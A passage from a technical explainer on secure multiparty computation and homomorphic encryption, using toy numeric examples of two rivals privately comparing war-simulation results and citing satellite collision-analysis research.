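Suppose A's score is 2 (10 in binary) and B's is 3 (11). At the lowest position, a is 0 and b is 1, so c becomes 0 ⊕ (0 AND 1), which is 0. At the next position, both bits are 1, so c becomes 1 ⊕ (1 AND 1). This is again 0, which means A is not stronger.

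B computes this without seeing any of these bits. It has two labels that A sent for A's score and two that it obtained by oblivious transfer for its own. It decrypts one row of the first AND gate's table, uses the resulting label to decrypt one row of the second, and finishes with a single label for the last wire. A has also sent a decoding table for that wire only, which shows B that its label stands for 0. B then sends the label to A. B could lie if it sent only the bit, but it cannot produce the label for 1 because it has never seen that label.

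The two-bit circuit also contains six XOR gates, which need no tables. In 2008 Kolesnikov and Schneider found that A could choose the labels so that the two on every wire differ by the same secret string Δ. U1 is then U0 ⊕ Δ, and V1 is V0 ⊕ Δ. For an XOR gate, A sets W0 to U0 ⊕ V0. B just XORs the two labels it holds, which gives

(U0 ⊕ uΔ) ⊕ (V0 ⊕ vΔ) = W0 ⊕ (u ⊕ v)Δ.

This is the correct label for u ⊕ v.

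The rivals can use a garbled circuit only once. If they reused it after B's forces had changed, B would receive the second label for every input bit that was different. B could then XOR the two labels of any one of those wires to get Δ, and use Δ to open every row of every table.

### The size of the real comparison

The strength scores in the running example, 10,000 and 10,880, both fit in 14 bits. The circuit needs one AND gate and three XOR gates per bit, so comparing the scores takes 14 AND gates and 42 XOR gates.

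Because sending the tables is usually the slowest part, cryptographers have tried hard to shrink them. One saving is to choose an output label that makes the first row all zeros, which A then does not need to send. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, reduced the table to two rows. Their method picks a random bit r, which A knows, and splits the gate in two:

u AND v = (u AND r) ⊕ (u AND (r ⊕ v)).

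B sees r ⊕ v but learns nothing about v from it, because r is random. Each half gate now has an input that one of the parties knows, so A can encrypt each half gate in a single row.

Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme of the kind then known could use fewer than two rows per AND gate. In *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, Rosulek and Roy avoided this limit by splitting each label in half and using random control bits to determine how B combines the halves. Each AND gate in their scheme takes one and a half times the length of a label, plus 5 bits.

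| Method | Bits per AND gate | Bits per XOR gate | Bytes for the 14-bit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rows for every gate | 512 | 512 | 3,584 |
| Three rows, free XOR | 384 | 0 | 672 |
| Half gates | 256 | 0 | 448 |
| Rosulek and Roy | 197 | 0 | 345 |

For a circuit this small, the tables no longer make up most of the data sent. By Kolesnikov and colleagues' formulas, the oblivious transfers for 14 input bits take about 2,700 bytes, and delivering the labels takes about 700 more. With Rosulek and Roy's tables, the whole comparison requires roughly 3.7 kilobytes.

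The parties can send most of this data before a crisis. A can send the garbled circuit in advance because it does not depend on either side's score. The parties can also run the oblivious transfers in advance on random bits and random strings. During the crisis, B XORs its true input bits with the random bits and sends A the result. A replies with the labels, masked with the random strings in the order that B's message determines. These two messages total only about 700 bytes.

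Newer methods send much less data but need much more computation. In *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate*, Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced most of each table with homomorphic encryption. A sends an encrypted random seed, both parties expand it into a long series of encrypted random bits, and A then sends one bit per gate to turn these into a working circuit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the idea more practical in *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (2025), sending no data for XOR gates and 5 bits for each AND gate. Garbling AES-128, a standard encryption circuit, still took two minutes on one processor core.

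These methods would not help with the 14-bit comparison, because the encrypted seed consists of about 128 ciphertexts, which would take 2 kilobytes even if each were as short as a label. The methods could help rivals who run a large simulation over a slow connection and have plenty of computing power, as two advanced AI systems might.

### Splitting numbers into shares

In secret sharing, both rivals do the same work. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson introduced the approach for logic circuits in 1987, and it works equally well for whole numbers.

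Suppose the parties compute modulo 101, meaning they divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder. They want to calculate how effective A's missiles are against B, which in the running example is 0.020 × 0.2. A writes its number as 20 thousandths and B writes its number as 2 tenths. The product should be 40 ten-thousandths, or 0.0040.

A splits its 20 by choosing a random number, 73, for B and keeping 48 for itself. The two shares add up to 121, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 101. B learns nothing from the 73, because A was just as likely to send any other number. B splits its 2 the same way, giving A 35 and keeping 68.

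To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder because the product (48 + 73) × (35 + 68) includes 48 × 68, and no party knows both numbers.

In 1992 Donald Beaver showed how to solve this with a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three, but neither knows any of them in full. They can prepare triples long before they need them, because the triples have nothing to do with the secrets. Here x is A's firepower and y is the share of missiles that B's interceptors let through:

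| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 48 | 73 |
| y | 2 | 35 | 68 |
| a | 57 | 12 | 45 |
| b | 88 | 30 | 58 |
| c = ab | 67 | 95 | 73 |

The parties first reveal d = x − a. A announces 48 − 12 = 36 and B announces 73 − 45 = 28, so d = 64. They reveal e = y − b in the same way, with A announcing 5 and B announcing 10, so e = 15. Neither number reveals anything about x or y. For any x, exactly one value of a makes d equal 64, and all values of a are equally likely.

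Since x is d + a and y is e + b,

xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.

Both parties know d and e, so each can multiply its share of b by d and its share of a by e. One party, here A, also adds de.

- A computes 64 × 15 + 64 × 30 + 15 × 12 + 95, which leaves 24.
- B computes 64 × 58 + 15 × 45 + 73, which leaves 16.

The shares add up to 40, the correct answer, but neither party has seen it. They can use these shares directly in the next step, which adds the 0.0060, or 60 ten-thousandths, that A's guns contribute to its effectiveness. If A's share of 60 is 90 and B's is 71, A adds 90 to 24 and gets 13, and B adds 71 to 16 and gets 87. They now share the number 100, which represents A's total effectiveness of 0.0100.

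The parties must use a new triple for every multiplication. If they used the same a to hide two secrets, x and x′, the difference between the two announced values would be x − x′.

A and B can make the triples themselves. Each picks a random share of a and a random share of b. The difficult part is again computing a product such as A's share of a times B's share of b, which they can do with oblivious transfer. For each binary digit of B's share, A picks a random number r and offers B either r or the sum of r and A's share times that digit's place value. B takes the first if the digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The numbers B receives add up to the product plus all of A's random numbers. B keeps this sum as its share of the product, and A keeps the negative of the total of its random numbers.

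Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's original protocol for bits works without triples. Each party holds one share of a bit, and the XOR of the two shares is the true value. For an AND gate, B holds one share of each input, so there are four possible combinations. A computes the gate's output for all four, masks each answer with the same random bit r and lets B choose the right one by oblivious transfer. B keeps what it receives as its share of the output, and A keeps r.

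### Depth and the number of rounds

A garbled circuit needs only a few messages, however long the computation is. A sends the tables and the labels, and B does the rest alone. With secret sharing, the parties can do independent multiplications in the same round, but a multiplication that depends on another's result has to wait for a later round. The number of rounds therefore grows with the depth of the circuit, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent multiplications.

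The 14-bit comparison has a depth of 14, because each AND gate needs the running bit from the one before. A circuit that compares pairs of neighbouring bits, then pairs of pairs, and so on has a depth of about 5 but more gates. A war simulation is much deeper, because the losses in each step depend on who survived the previous one. Suppose each step needs one round to multiply and five to check whether a side has run out of units. A simulation of 1,000 steps takes 6,000 rounds. If messages take 50 milliseconds to travel between the rivals' computers, the parties spend five minutes waiting for them. Running the simulation 10,000 times with different random numbers multiplies the data by 10,000 but does not add to this wait, because all the runs can share the same rounds.

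Secret sharing is far better than garbled circuits at arithmetic. By Kolesnikov and colleagues' formula, a circuit for multiplying two 32-bit numbers has 2,016 AND gates, which take about 50 kilobytes even with Rosulek and Roy's tables. With a triple, each party announces two numbers. Using 64-bit numbers to leave room for the product, the parties send 32 bytes in all, plus whatever was needed to prepare the triple. For 50 kinds of weapon and 50 kinds of target, the 2,500 secret products would take about 124 megabytes as a garbled circuit, but only 80 kilobytes in a single round with secret sharing once the triples were ready.

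Secret sharing therefore suits simulations that do a lot of arithmetic in parallel, such as those with large tables of weapons and targets or plans represented as neural networks. Garbled circuits suit long sequences of yes-or-no decisions, especially when the parties are far apart. Many simulations contain both kinds of work, and the parties can switch between methods partway through. To move a shared number into a garbled circuit, each party enters its share as an input, and the circuit first adds the two shares.

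### Catching a rival that cheats

None of this is safe against a malicious rival. A could garble a different circuit, such as one in which A always wins or one that outputs part of B's war plan instead of the verdict. The tables would look just as random to B as the correct ones. Secret sharing is even easier to sabotage. In the example above, B could subtract 30 from its share of A's effectiveness. The shared number would drop from 100 to 70 and A's strength score from 10,000 to 7,000, and A would not notice.

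The standard defence for secret sharing comes from SPDZ, a protocol that Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published in 2012. It attaches an authentication code, or tag, to every shared number. The parties first create a random key k, which they share so that neither knows it. For every shared number x, they also hold shares of its tag, kx. Tags are easy to update because the tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, and multiplying a number by a public constant multiplies its tag by the same constant.

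Suppose the key k is 33, with A holding a share of 80 and B a share of 54. A's effectiveness is 100, so the tag on that value is 33 × 100, which is 68 modulo 101. A's share of the tag is 25 and B's is 43. When the parties reveal the effectiveness value, B cheats and makes it appear to be 70. Each party now multiplies the revealed value by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the tag.

- A gets 80 × 70 − 25, which leaves 20.
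- B gets 54 × 70 − 43, which leaves 0.

If the result were honest, the two numbers would cancel out, but here they add up to 20, so A knows that something is wrong. B could have avoided detection by announcing 81 instead of 0, but it would have needed to know k to work that out, because an error of ε in the revealed number changes the total by kε. B also can't wait for A's number and then adjust its own, because both parties first send a hash of their number combined with a random string, which commits them to the number without revealing it.

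B can still guess k, and with only 101 possible keys it would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Real systems use much larger keys, and a guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds about once in 2^128 attempts. The parties can also check a random combination of everything they have revealed instead of checking every number separately, as long as they do so before revealing the verdict.

A rival could also cheat earlier by helping to make a triple in which c is not ab. To test a triple, the parties use up a second one, (a′, b′, c′). They jointly choose a random number r, reveal ρ = ra − a′ and σ = b − b′, and check that

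rc − c′ − σa′ − ρb′ − ρσ = 0.

The left side is always zero if both triples are correct. If c is wrong by ε and c′ by ε′, the left side equals rε − ε′. A cheating party could make this zero only by predicting r, which the parties choose after the triples are fixed.

An older defence for garbled circuits is to have A garble dozens of copies. B picks some at random, has A show how it made them, and runs the rest. This catches a garbler that tampers with many copies, but it multiplies the traffic. Having B complain when it gets stuck isn't enough protection either. If A spoils one row of one table, B gets stuck only if its secret bits lead to that row, so whether B complains tells A something about those bits.

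Authenticated garbling removes this leak without the extra copies. The parties prepare the circuit together and hide the value on each wire with a random bit that neither of them knows in full. A can still corrupt a row, but it does not know which secret values select that row, so whether B can finish the evaluation no longer depends on B's input. Authentication codes on the random bits let B check that A garbled each gate correctly.

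This protection now adds very little to the size of the tables. In *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, each AND gate takes 257 bits, one more than with ordinary half gates. The scheme also cuts the one-way traffic for preparing each gate from about 200 bits, at a common security setting, to 2. It replaces the authentication codes on wire values with dual execution, a check in which each party garbles a circuit for the other and the two results must agree. *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-bit method to malicious parties, using at most 2 bits per gate in total. It relies on the same slow homomorphic operations as the semi-honest version.

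These checks and a secure form of oblivious transfer give two rivals what cryptographers call security with abort. The protocol is private, in that a cheat learns only what it can infer from the verdict, and correct, in that the honest side will almost never accept a wrong result. The checks cannot detect the false inputs that Yao warned about or force a rival to finish. When a check fails, the honest side can only stop, and a cheat can stop at any time, including just after it learns the verdict and before the other side does.

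### Adding a third computer

The work becomes much easier if a third party, C, joins and at most one of the three is corrupt. C needs no secrets of its own and could be a neutral state or an independent AI system.

In replicated secret sharing, three parties, A, B and C, split each number into three pieces. A holds the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Each party is missing one piece, so none can work out the number alone, but any two together can.

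For the missile example, let the pieces of 20 be 48, 30 and 43, and the pieces of 2 be 35, 50 and 18. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products of one piece by another. Because the pieces overlap, there is always a party that holds both factors:

- A computes 48 × 35 + 48 × 50 + 30 × 35, which leaves 80.
- B computes 30 × 50 + 30 × 18 + 43 × 50, which leaves 49.
- C computes 43 × 18 + 43 × 35 + 48 × 18, which leaves 12.

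The three results add up to 141, which leaves 40. Each party then adds a random mask to its result. The three masks add up to zero, and the parties can generate them from keys they exchanged at the start. Each party sends its masked result to one neighbour, so everyone again holds two of the three pieces. The parties need no triples or oblivious transfer, and each sends only one number per multiplication. They still need one round for each layer of multiplications.

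An older method by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson shows why three parties can do this when two cannot. It hides a secret as the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party holds one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about where the line crosses. To multiply two secrets, each party multiplies its two points, but the results lie on a parabola, and it takes three points to find a parabola. If the parties' points are at 1, 2 and 3, the parabola q satisfies

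q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3).

The parties use this formula to turn the product back into points on a new line. This takes three points, so two parties are not enough. In general, the method needs more than twice as many parties as there are corrupt ones. Its privacy does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, whereas two rivals on their own need such a problem for oblivious transfer.

Three parties can also catch cheating with less effort. When they reveal a number, each is missing only one piece and receives it from both of the others. If one of them lies, the two versions differ, so the parties need no authentication codes to check revealed numbers. A corrupt party could still send a wrong result after a multiplication, so the parties need a further check, such as the test for faulty triples. If a majority of the parties are honest and they can broadcast messages reliably, some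 protocols also deliver the verdict to every honest party even if the corrupt one drops out.

C could collude with one side. If C secretly gave its pieces to A, A would have all three pieces of everything B had entered. The protocol would still run normally and produce the correct verdict, and B could not detect the collusion. A two-party protocol keeps B's secrets safe even if everyone else works against B.

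## Homomorphic encryption under a jointly held key

With garbled circuits and secret sharing, the amount of data the rivals exchange grows with the size of the simulation. With homomorphic encryption, they send each other their encrypted inputs once, either of them can run the whole simulation on the encrypted data, and they cooperate again only to decrypt the verdict. However, every operation takes far more computation.

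### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Modern schemes hide a message behind a large number that only the key holder can calculate, and add a small random error called noise. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, describe a simple version. The secret key s is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random list a of the same length and calculates

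b = ⟨s, a⟩ + m + e (mod q),

where ⟨s, a⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, e is the noise and q is a large public number. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

In a toy version, the key is the single number 213 and q is 10,000,000, so every result keeps only its last seven digits. The sender multiplies each message by 100 to leave room for the noise. To encrypt A's missile firepower of 20, the sender picks a = 3,504,127. Multiplying this by 213 leaves 6,379,051, and adding 2,000 for the message and 3 for the noise gives b = 6,381,054. In the same way, the sender encrypts 2, which stands for the share of missiles that B's interceptors let through, as (9,180,264, 5,396,431), with noise of −1.

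The key holder decrypts the first ciphertext by subtracting 213 × a from b, which leaves 2,003, and rounding to the nearest hundred. Without noise, anyone who knew enough of the messages could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. Cryptographers believe that noise makes this infeasible for real keys, which have thousands of entries. The key holder can publish encryptions of zero as a public key. Others can then encrypt a message by adding it to a random combination of these.

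To add two encrypted numbers, the evaluator (whoever runs the computation) adds the ciphertexts part by part. Multiplication relies on the identity

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The left side is the product of the two noisy messages. The evaluator does not know s, but it can calculate b₁b₂ = 7,618,274, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ = 9,888,993 and a₁a₂ = 949,528. The key holder substitutes s = 213 and gets 398,597. Each message was scaled by 100, so the key holder divides by 10,000 and rounds 39.86 to 40, the same product the rivals calculated earlier with secret sharing. In practice, the evaluator reduces the three parts to two before decryption, using a published encryption of s².

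### Noise and bootstrapping

The noise in the two original ciphertexts was 3 percent and 1 percent of the gap between neighbouring messages, and in the product it is 14 percent. If the evaluator squared the product, the key holder would get about 1,589 instead of 1,600, and rounding could not correct the error. A larger q allows more multiplications in a row but makes every operation slower.

In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced bootstrapping, a way to reset the noise. Decryption is a computation, so the evaluator can carry it out on encrypted data. The key holder publishes the secret key encrypted under a second key. The evaluator encrypts the noisy ciphertext again under the second key, then uses the encrypted secret key to remove the inner layer of encryption. This leaves the message encrypted under the second key, with only the noise that the procedure added.

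Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can handle more multiplications than decryption uses. *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) uses settings that allow 26 multiplications in a row. Each bootstrapping used 16 of them, which left 10 for the calculation.

### Approximate numbers or exact bits

CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, treats the noise as one more rounding error instead of rounding it away. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* describes how the scheme places the noise after the significant figures of the message. In the toy example, the key holder would accept 39.86 as an approximation of 40.

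CKKS suits the numerical part of a combat model, which mostly multiplies unit counts by loss rates. It also packs many numbers into separate slots of one ciphertext and operates on them all at once. With a key of 65,536 entries, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, enough to hold both sides' unit counts for all 10,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation.

Comparisons are much harder. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the evaluator has to use a polynomial to approximate the test of whether a number is positive. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a comparison of the main schemes, explains that such polynomials are never accurate close to zero, and that they need a higher degree to be accurate closer to it. If the evaluator scales the strength scores so that the largest possible 14-bit score is 1, the scores of 10,000 and 10,880 differ by about 0.054, while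 scores of 10,000 and 10,001 would differ by only 0.00006. A step-by-step simulation faces the same difficulty throughout because it must repeatedly check whether a side's numbers have reached zero.

Another scheme, TFHE, encrypts each bit separately and computes logic gates exactly. It suits the final comparison, which needs only 14 AND gates, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers can take 30 seconds, according to the same study.

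The rivals could simulate the war in CKKS and then switch to TFHE to compute the verdict. However, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of bits, from 44 seconds for 6-bit inputs to 163 seconds for 8-bit inputs. At that rate of growth, 14-bit inputs would take more than two hours.

A garbled circuit is probably a better way to finish. A adds an encrypted random number to the encrypted result, and the rivals decrypt the sum so that only B sees it. B's sum and A's random number are shares of the result, and the rivals can enter both into a small garbled circuit. Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider designed their comparison circuit for this kind of switch from homomorphic encryption to a garbled circuit.

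### Splitting the key

Ordinary homomorphic encryption assumes a single key holder. If both rivals encrypted their inputs with A's public key, A could read everything B sent.

*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and Wichs, 2011) describes a better arrangement for two parties. A encrypts its input and sends it to B, which computes on it together with its own unencrypted input and sends back only the encrypted output. B's input never leaves B's machine, but the noise in the output depends on that input, so B must add more noise to hide this dependence. Only A can decrypt the output, so B must trust A to report it truthfully. A must also trust B to run the right program.

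Threshold encryption gives each rival half of the key, so that neither can decrypt anything alone. It works as follows.

1. The rivals agree on a random public a. A picks a secret number s_A and publishes a × s_A plus noise, and B does the same with s_B. The two published numbers add up to an encryption of zero under the joint key s_A + s_B, which serves as the public key. If A picks 82 and B picks 131, the joint key is 213, but neither knows it. They also jointly create the encrypted keys needed for multiplication and bootstrapping.
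2. Each rival encrypts its input with the public key and sends it to the other.
3. One or both of them run the simulation on the ciphertexts.
4. For the final ciphertext (a, b), A sends a × s_A plus fresh noise and B sends a × s_B plus fresh noise. These are their partial decryptions. Each rival subtracts both from b and rounds the result to get the verdict.

Suppose a verdict of 1 means that B wins, the simulation has multiplied the verdict by 1,000,000, and the final ciphertext is (2,417,533, 5,933,126). A adds noise of 131,204 and sends 8,368,910. B adds noise of −88,950 and sends 6,607,873. Subtracting both from 5,933,126, modulo 10,000,000, leaves 956,343, which rounds to 1,000,000, so B wins. If A had left out the noise, B could have divided A's number by 2,417,533 and obtained A's half of the key.

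OpenFHE, an open-source library, creates the joint key in a chain, with each party adding its part to the previous party's public key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) used this method to fit a statistical model across several sites. Every coefficient came within 1.73 × 10⁻¹² of the result from unencrypted data, so splitting the key need not reduce accuracy much.

The basic steps are safe only if both rivals follow them. If B sees A's contribution to the public key first, it can publish a contribution that cancels A's and leaves a public key whose secret key only B knows. To prevent this, each rival must prove that it knows the secret behind its contribution. B could also falsify the verdict by adding or subtracting 1,000,000 in its partial decryption, so each rival must also prove that it computed its partial decryption correctly.

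Decryption itself can be very fast. In *Tulva*, Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) built a system for 512 key holders, any 16 of whom can decrypt. After half a second of public preparation, each partial decryption takes 3.7 milliseconds and combining them takes 0.5 milliseconds. However, the system needs a trusted dealer to hand out the keys, which two rivals don't have. The method also does not directly support CKKS.

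Another option is multi-key encryption, in which each rival creates its own key and the evaluator combines ciphertexts made under different keys. The evaluator's work grows with the number of parties, but Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Collision-Risk Assessment for LEO Satellites*, consider this manageable for two parties.

### Checking the evaluator

Encryption hides the data from the evaluator but does not ensure that the evaluator runs the right program. B could skip the simulation and present the ciphertext of A's weak point as the result. If A helped to decrypt it, B would learn where the weak point is.

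A dishonest evaluator may also try to learn the secret key. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes malformed ciphertexts that decrypt to parts of the secret key, and argues that evaluators should prove they did the agreed computation.

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs even less information. The evaluator never sees a decrypted result, only whether the key holder accepts it or rejects it as out of range. The evaluator crafts each ciphertext so that this answer depends on whether a guess about part of the key is right. The attack recovered the whole key in every test. It took about 6,800 answers for a key with 4,096 entries, about 109,000 for one with 65,536, and 338 for one with 4,096 entries of which only 32 were nonzero.

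Those attacks targeted a single key holder, but a similar attack could work against rivals who jointly decrypt a result and visibly react to it. A war simulation produces one verdict, not thousands, so the rivals can largely avoid this attack by creating a new key for each simulation and refusing to retry after a failure.

Two rivals can also check each other's work by both running the evaluation and comparing the final ciphertexts, which they decrypt only if these match exactly. This works because the evaluation can run without any random choices once the program and the encrypted inputs are fixed. It doubles the total computation but not the waiting time. The comparison does not catch bad inputs, because both rivals use the same ones, so each must also prove that it encrypted its inputs properly and knows what they contain. Otherwise B could submit a copy of one of A's ciphertexts as its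 own.

### How a released result can expose the key

The error in a CKKS result can reveal the secret key. In the toy example, suppose the key holder decrypts the first ciphertext and announces 2,003 without rounding. Anyone who has the ciphertext can subtract this from b and get 6,379,051, which is exactly 213 × 3,504,127 modulo q. Dividing by 3,504,127 modulo q gives the key, 213. If the key holder had announced 2,000 instead, the equation would be off by 3. The encryption relies on such inexact equations being hard to solve with a real key.

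Li and Micciancio discovered this attack, which requires no interference with the computation. They tested it on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, the main open-source libraries for CKKS at the time, using keys of 65,536 entries and common computations on encrypted data, such as variance. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, and in most settings every run recovered the key. CKKS had met the usual definition of security, but that definition covers only attackers who see no decrypted results.

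*Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responds to an early version of the paper by examining which applications the attack affects. The attack does not affect someone who sends encrypted data to a cloud server and keeps the results private. Two rivals are much more exposed, because both receive the verdict and may both hold the final ciphertext. If B recovered the joint key, it could decrypt every input A had sent.

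The remedy is to add more noise before releasing the result. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* that this works if the noise is large enough to hide the worst error the computation could produce. They calculate that the usual 128-bit security level requires about 75 bits of noise, or about 45 bits if the parties accept a weaker 64-bit guarantee for the part of the protection that depends on the noise.

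Li and colleagues found that adding less noise to results with small errors is not secure, because the amount of noise then depends on the error it is supposed to hide.

The extra noise need not make a one-bit verdict less accurate. The rivals can multiply the verdict by a large enough number before adding the noise, as in the toy example, but this requires a larger q and therefore more computation.

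The noise in the partial decryptions can also protect a CKKS result. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that protecting the halves of the key takes more noise than this, so rivals who add enough to protect the key also protect the result. But they should decrypt each result only once, because either of them could average the noise away if they decrypted it repeatedly with fresh noise. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for training AI models jointly, adds noise only eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext, and its security analysis identifies repeated queries as a way to recover the key.

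Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) argue that general-purpose security definitions often lead to impractically large settings, and propose choosing the settings for one application instead. This suits rivals who have agreed on a simulation in advance, but they must then run exactly that computation. Attackers had already recovered keys from OpenFHE by choosing the settings for one computation and running another.

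Exact schemes can also be unsafe. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes recent attacks that recover their keys from decrypted results. Joint decryption adds another risk because the rivals see the number before they round it. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) points out that the unrounded number and the message together reveal the noise, which helps to reveal the key. Instead of adding extra noise, the rivals can do the rounding inside an MPC protocol so that nobody sees the unrounded number. Cini and colleagues note that this requires more interaction between the key holders.

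### Satellite collisions under encryption

Two research groups have designed ways to predict satellite collisions under homomorphic encryption. Lage and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, gave each pair of operators a joint CKKS key and used OpenFHE for the calculations. The collision probability is

P = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) ∬ exp(−½[(x/σ₁)² + (z/σ₂)²]) dx dz,

where σ₁ and σ₂ describe the uncertainty about the satellites' positions in two directions. The integral covers a disc whose radius is the sum of the satellites' radii.

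In their first version, the researchers calculated the function's values in advance and stored them in encrypted tables, so the evaluator only had to add up values. Adding 480 values took 0.16 seconds, and the result was within a millionth of a percent of the correct answer. But they assumed the evaluator could find the right table, which requires an encrypted comparison that they did not carry out. The same addition took 213 seconds with settings that allowed 26 multiplications in a row.

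They then calculated a single value of the function from encrypted inputs, replacing the exponential and the cosine with polynomials:

| Terms in the polynomials (exponential, cosine) | Bootstrappings | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 | 6 minutes | 54% |
| 5, 10 | 5 | 7 minutes | 0.0008% |
| 10, 10 | 7 | 11 minutes | 0.00009% |
| 10, 15 | 25 | 41 minutes | 0.009% |

Adding more terms improved accuracy only up to a point, because each bootstrapping and multiplication added error. The smallest error was still almost 90 times the roughly 0.000001 percent error of the standard unencrypted method. These times also exclude the divisions, whose results the researchers assumed were already available. A full integral needs hundreds of such values, although CKKS could calculate many of them in parallel.

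Operators need an answer at least 24 hours before a possible collision, and frequent updates. Lage and colleagues conclude that no existing scheme meets all the requirements. Two rivals might accept a much less accurate answer, since an error of one percentage point in the probability of winning may not change the settlement much. But simulating a war takes many more steps than evaluating a collision formula.

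*Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) presents a Monte Carlo version, which is closer to a war simulation. Two operators encrypt their data under a key that belongs to one of them, with a second layer of encryption that only a neutral server can remove. The server draws thousands of random positions and tests each one for a collision under encryption.

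Homomorphic encryption cannot divide or take square roots directly, so the server multiplies the encrypted number by a secret random factor and sends the result to the operator who holds the key. The operator decrypts it, does the calculation, and returns the answer encrypted. The server then removes the factor. To compare two numbers, the server disguises both in the same way, and the operator reports which is larger.

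The design assumes semi-honest parties and a server that does not collude with either operator. Suh and colleagues give no running times and leave a detailed security analysis for later. The server draws the random numbers and learns which of them led to a collision, so with enough samples it could infer a good deal about the satellites' positions and uncertainties. A war simulation would have to keep the random numbers and the result of each run encrypted until the evaluator had counted the victories.

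### Less communication but more computation

Threshold encryption needs only one or two exchanges to create the keys, one for the inputs and one for the partial decryptions. The parties don't interact during the computation itself, which *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* lists as a main advantage over other MPC methods. Another is that communication grows linearly with the number of parties instead of quadratically, but this hardly matters with two parties.

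The amount of data the rivals exchange depends on the inputs and the verdict, not on the length of the simulation. With the settings in Li and Micciancio's tests, a key of 65,536 entries and a 350-bit q, a ciphertext takes about 5.7 megabytes and holds up to 32,768 numbers. Settings that allow bootstrapping would make the ciphertext larger. The joint keys for multiplication and bootstrapping add more data, but the rivals can exchange these keys before a crisis. With secret sharing, the multiplications alone would take about 640 megabytes for 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps with two multiplications per step, even with the triples already prepared.

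Homomorphic encryption requires far more computation than secret sharing. The 1,000-step simulation that took five minutes of waiting with secret sharing is 6,000 multiplications deep, so it needs 600 bootstrappings if CKKS allows 10 multiplications between them. Based on Lage and colleagues' times, each bootstrapping and the calculations around it would take 90 to 100 seconds, so the simulation would take at least 15 hours. This is a rough extrapolation from one unoptimised program. Faster software or specialised chips would shorten the time, but accurate checks for whether a side has run out of units would probably need more multiplications than the example allows. All 10,000 runs could be computed together in the same 15 hours by using separate slots.

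Homomorphic encryption is therefore most useful when the simulation has few steps in sequence but many parallel runs, or when the connection between the rivals is slow or unreliable. Secret sharing is better for a long war and a fast connection, though a limited form of homomorphic encryption can still help with the preparation. SPDZ makes its triples with a scheme that needs to support only one layer of multiplication, which avoids bootstrapping.

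## What private simulation costs in practice

Satellite operators face a milder version of the rivals' problem when they want to check for collisions without showing each other their orbits. Cryptographers have worked on this since about 2010, and their timings are the best guide to how long a small private simulation of a physical process takes. For simulations in which AI agents make the decisions, the closest evidence comes from running language models on hidden data.

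### Satellites that might collide

In February 2009 the American communications satellite Iridium 33 and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided, destroying both. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, ground observations had suggested that the two would miss, but data from the instruments on board either one would have shown otherwise. Companies kept such data secret so that competitors could not work out what their satellites could do, and governments kept it secret for national security.

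One remedy is a trusted third party. *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, a 2014 report by Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi for the research organisation RAND, describes a data centre run by the company Analytical Graphics. The centre collected private data from satellite operators and used them to make 300 collision checks twice a day. Data from the operators of GPS satellites had reduced the average position error by 88 percent, but some operators would not give their data to any outsider. MPC could in theory replace the trusted company, but it had been too slow in practice, and the report examined whether newer protocols were fast enough.

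In 2010, DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to build protocols for this purpose. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, showed that the collision calculation was feasible on Sharemind, an MPC system from the Estonian company Cybernetica that splits data among three servers. They first had to build addition and multiplication for secret floating-point numbers, then use these to build the reciprocals, square roots, exponentials and error function that the collision formula needs.

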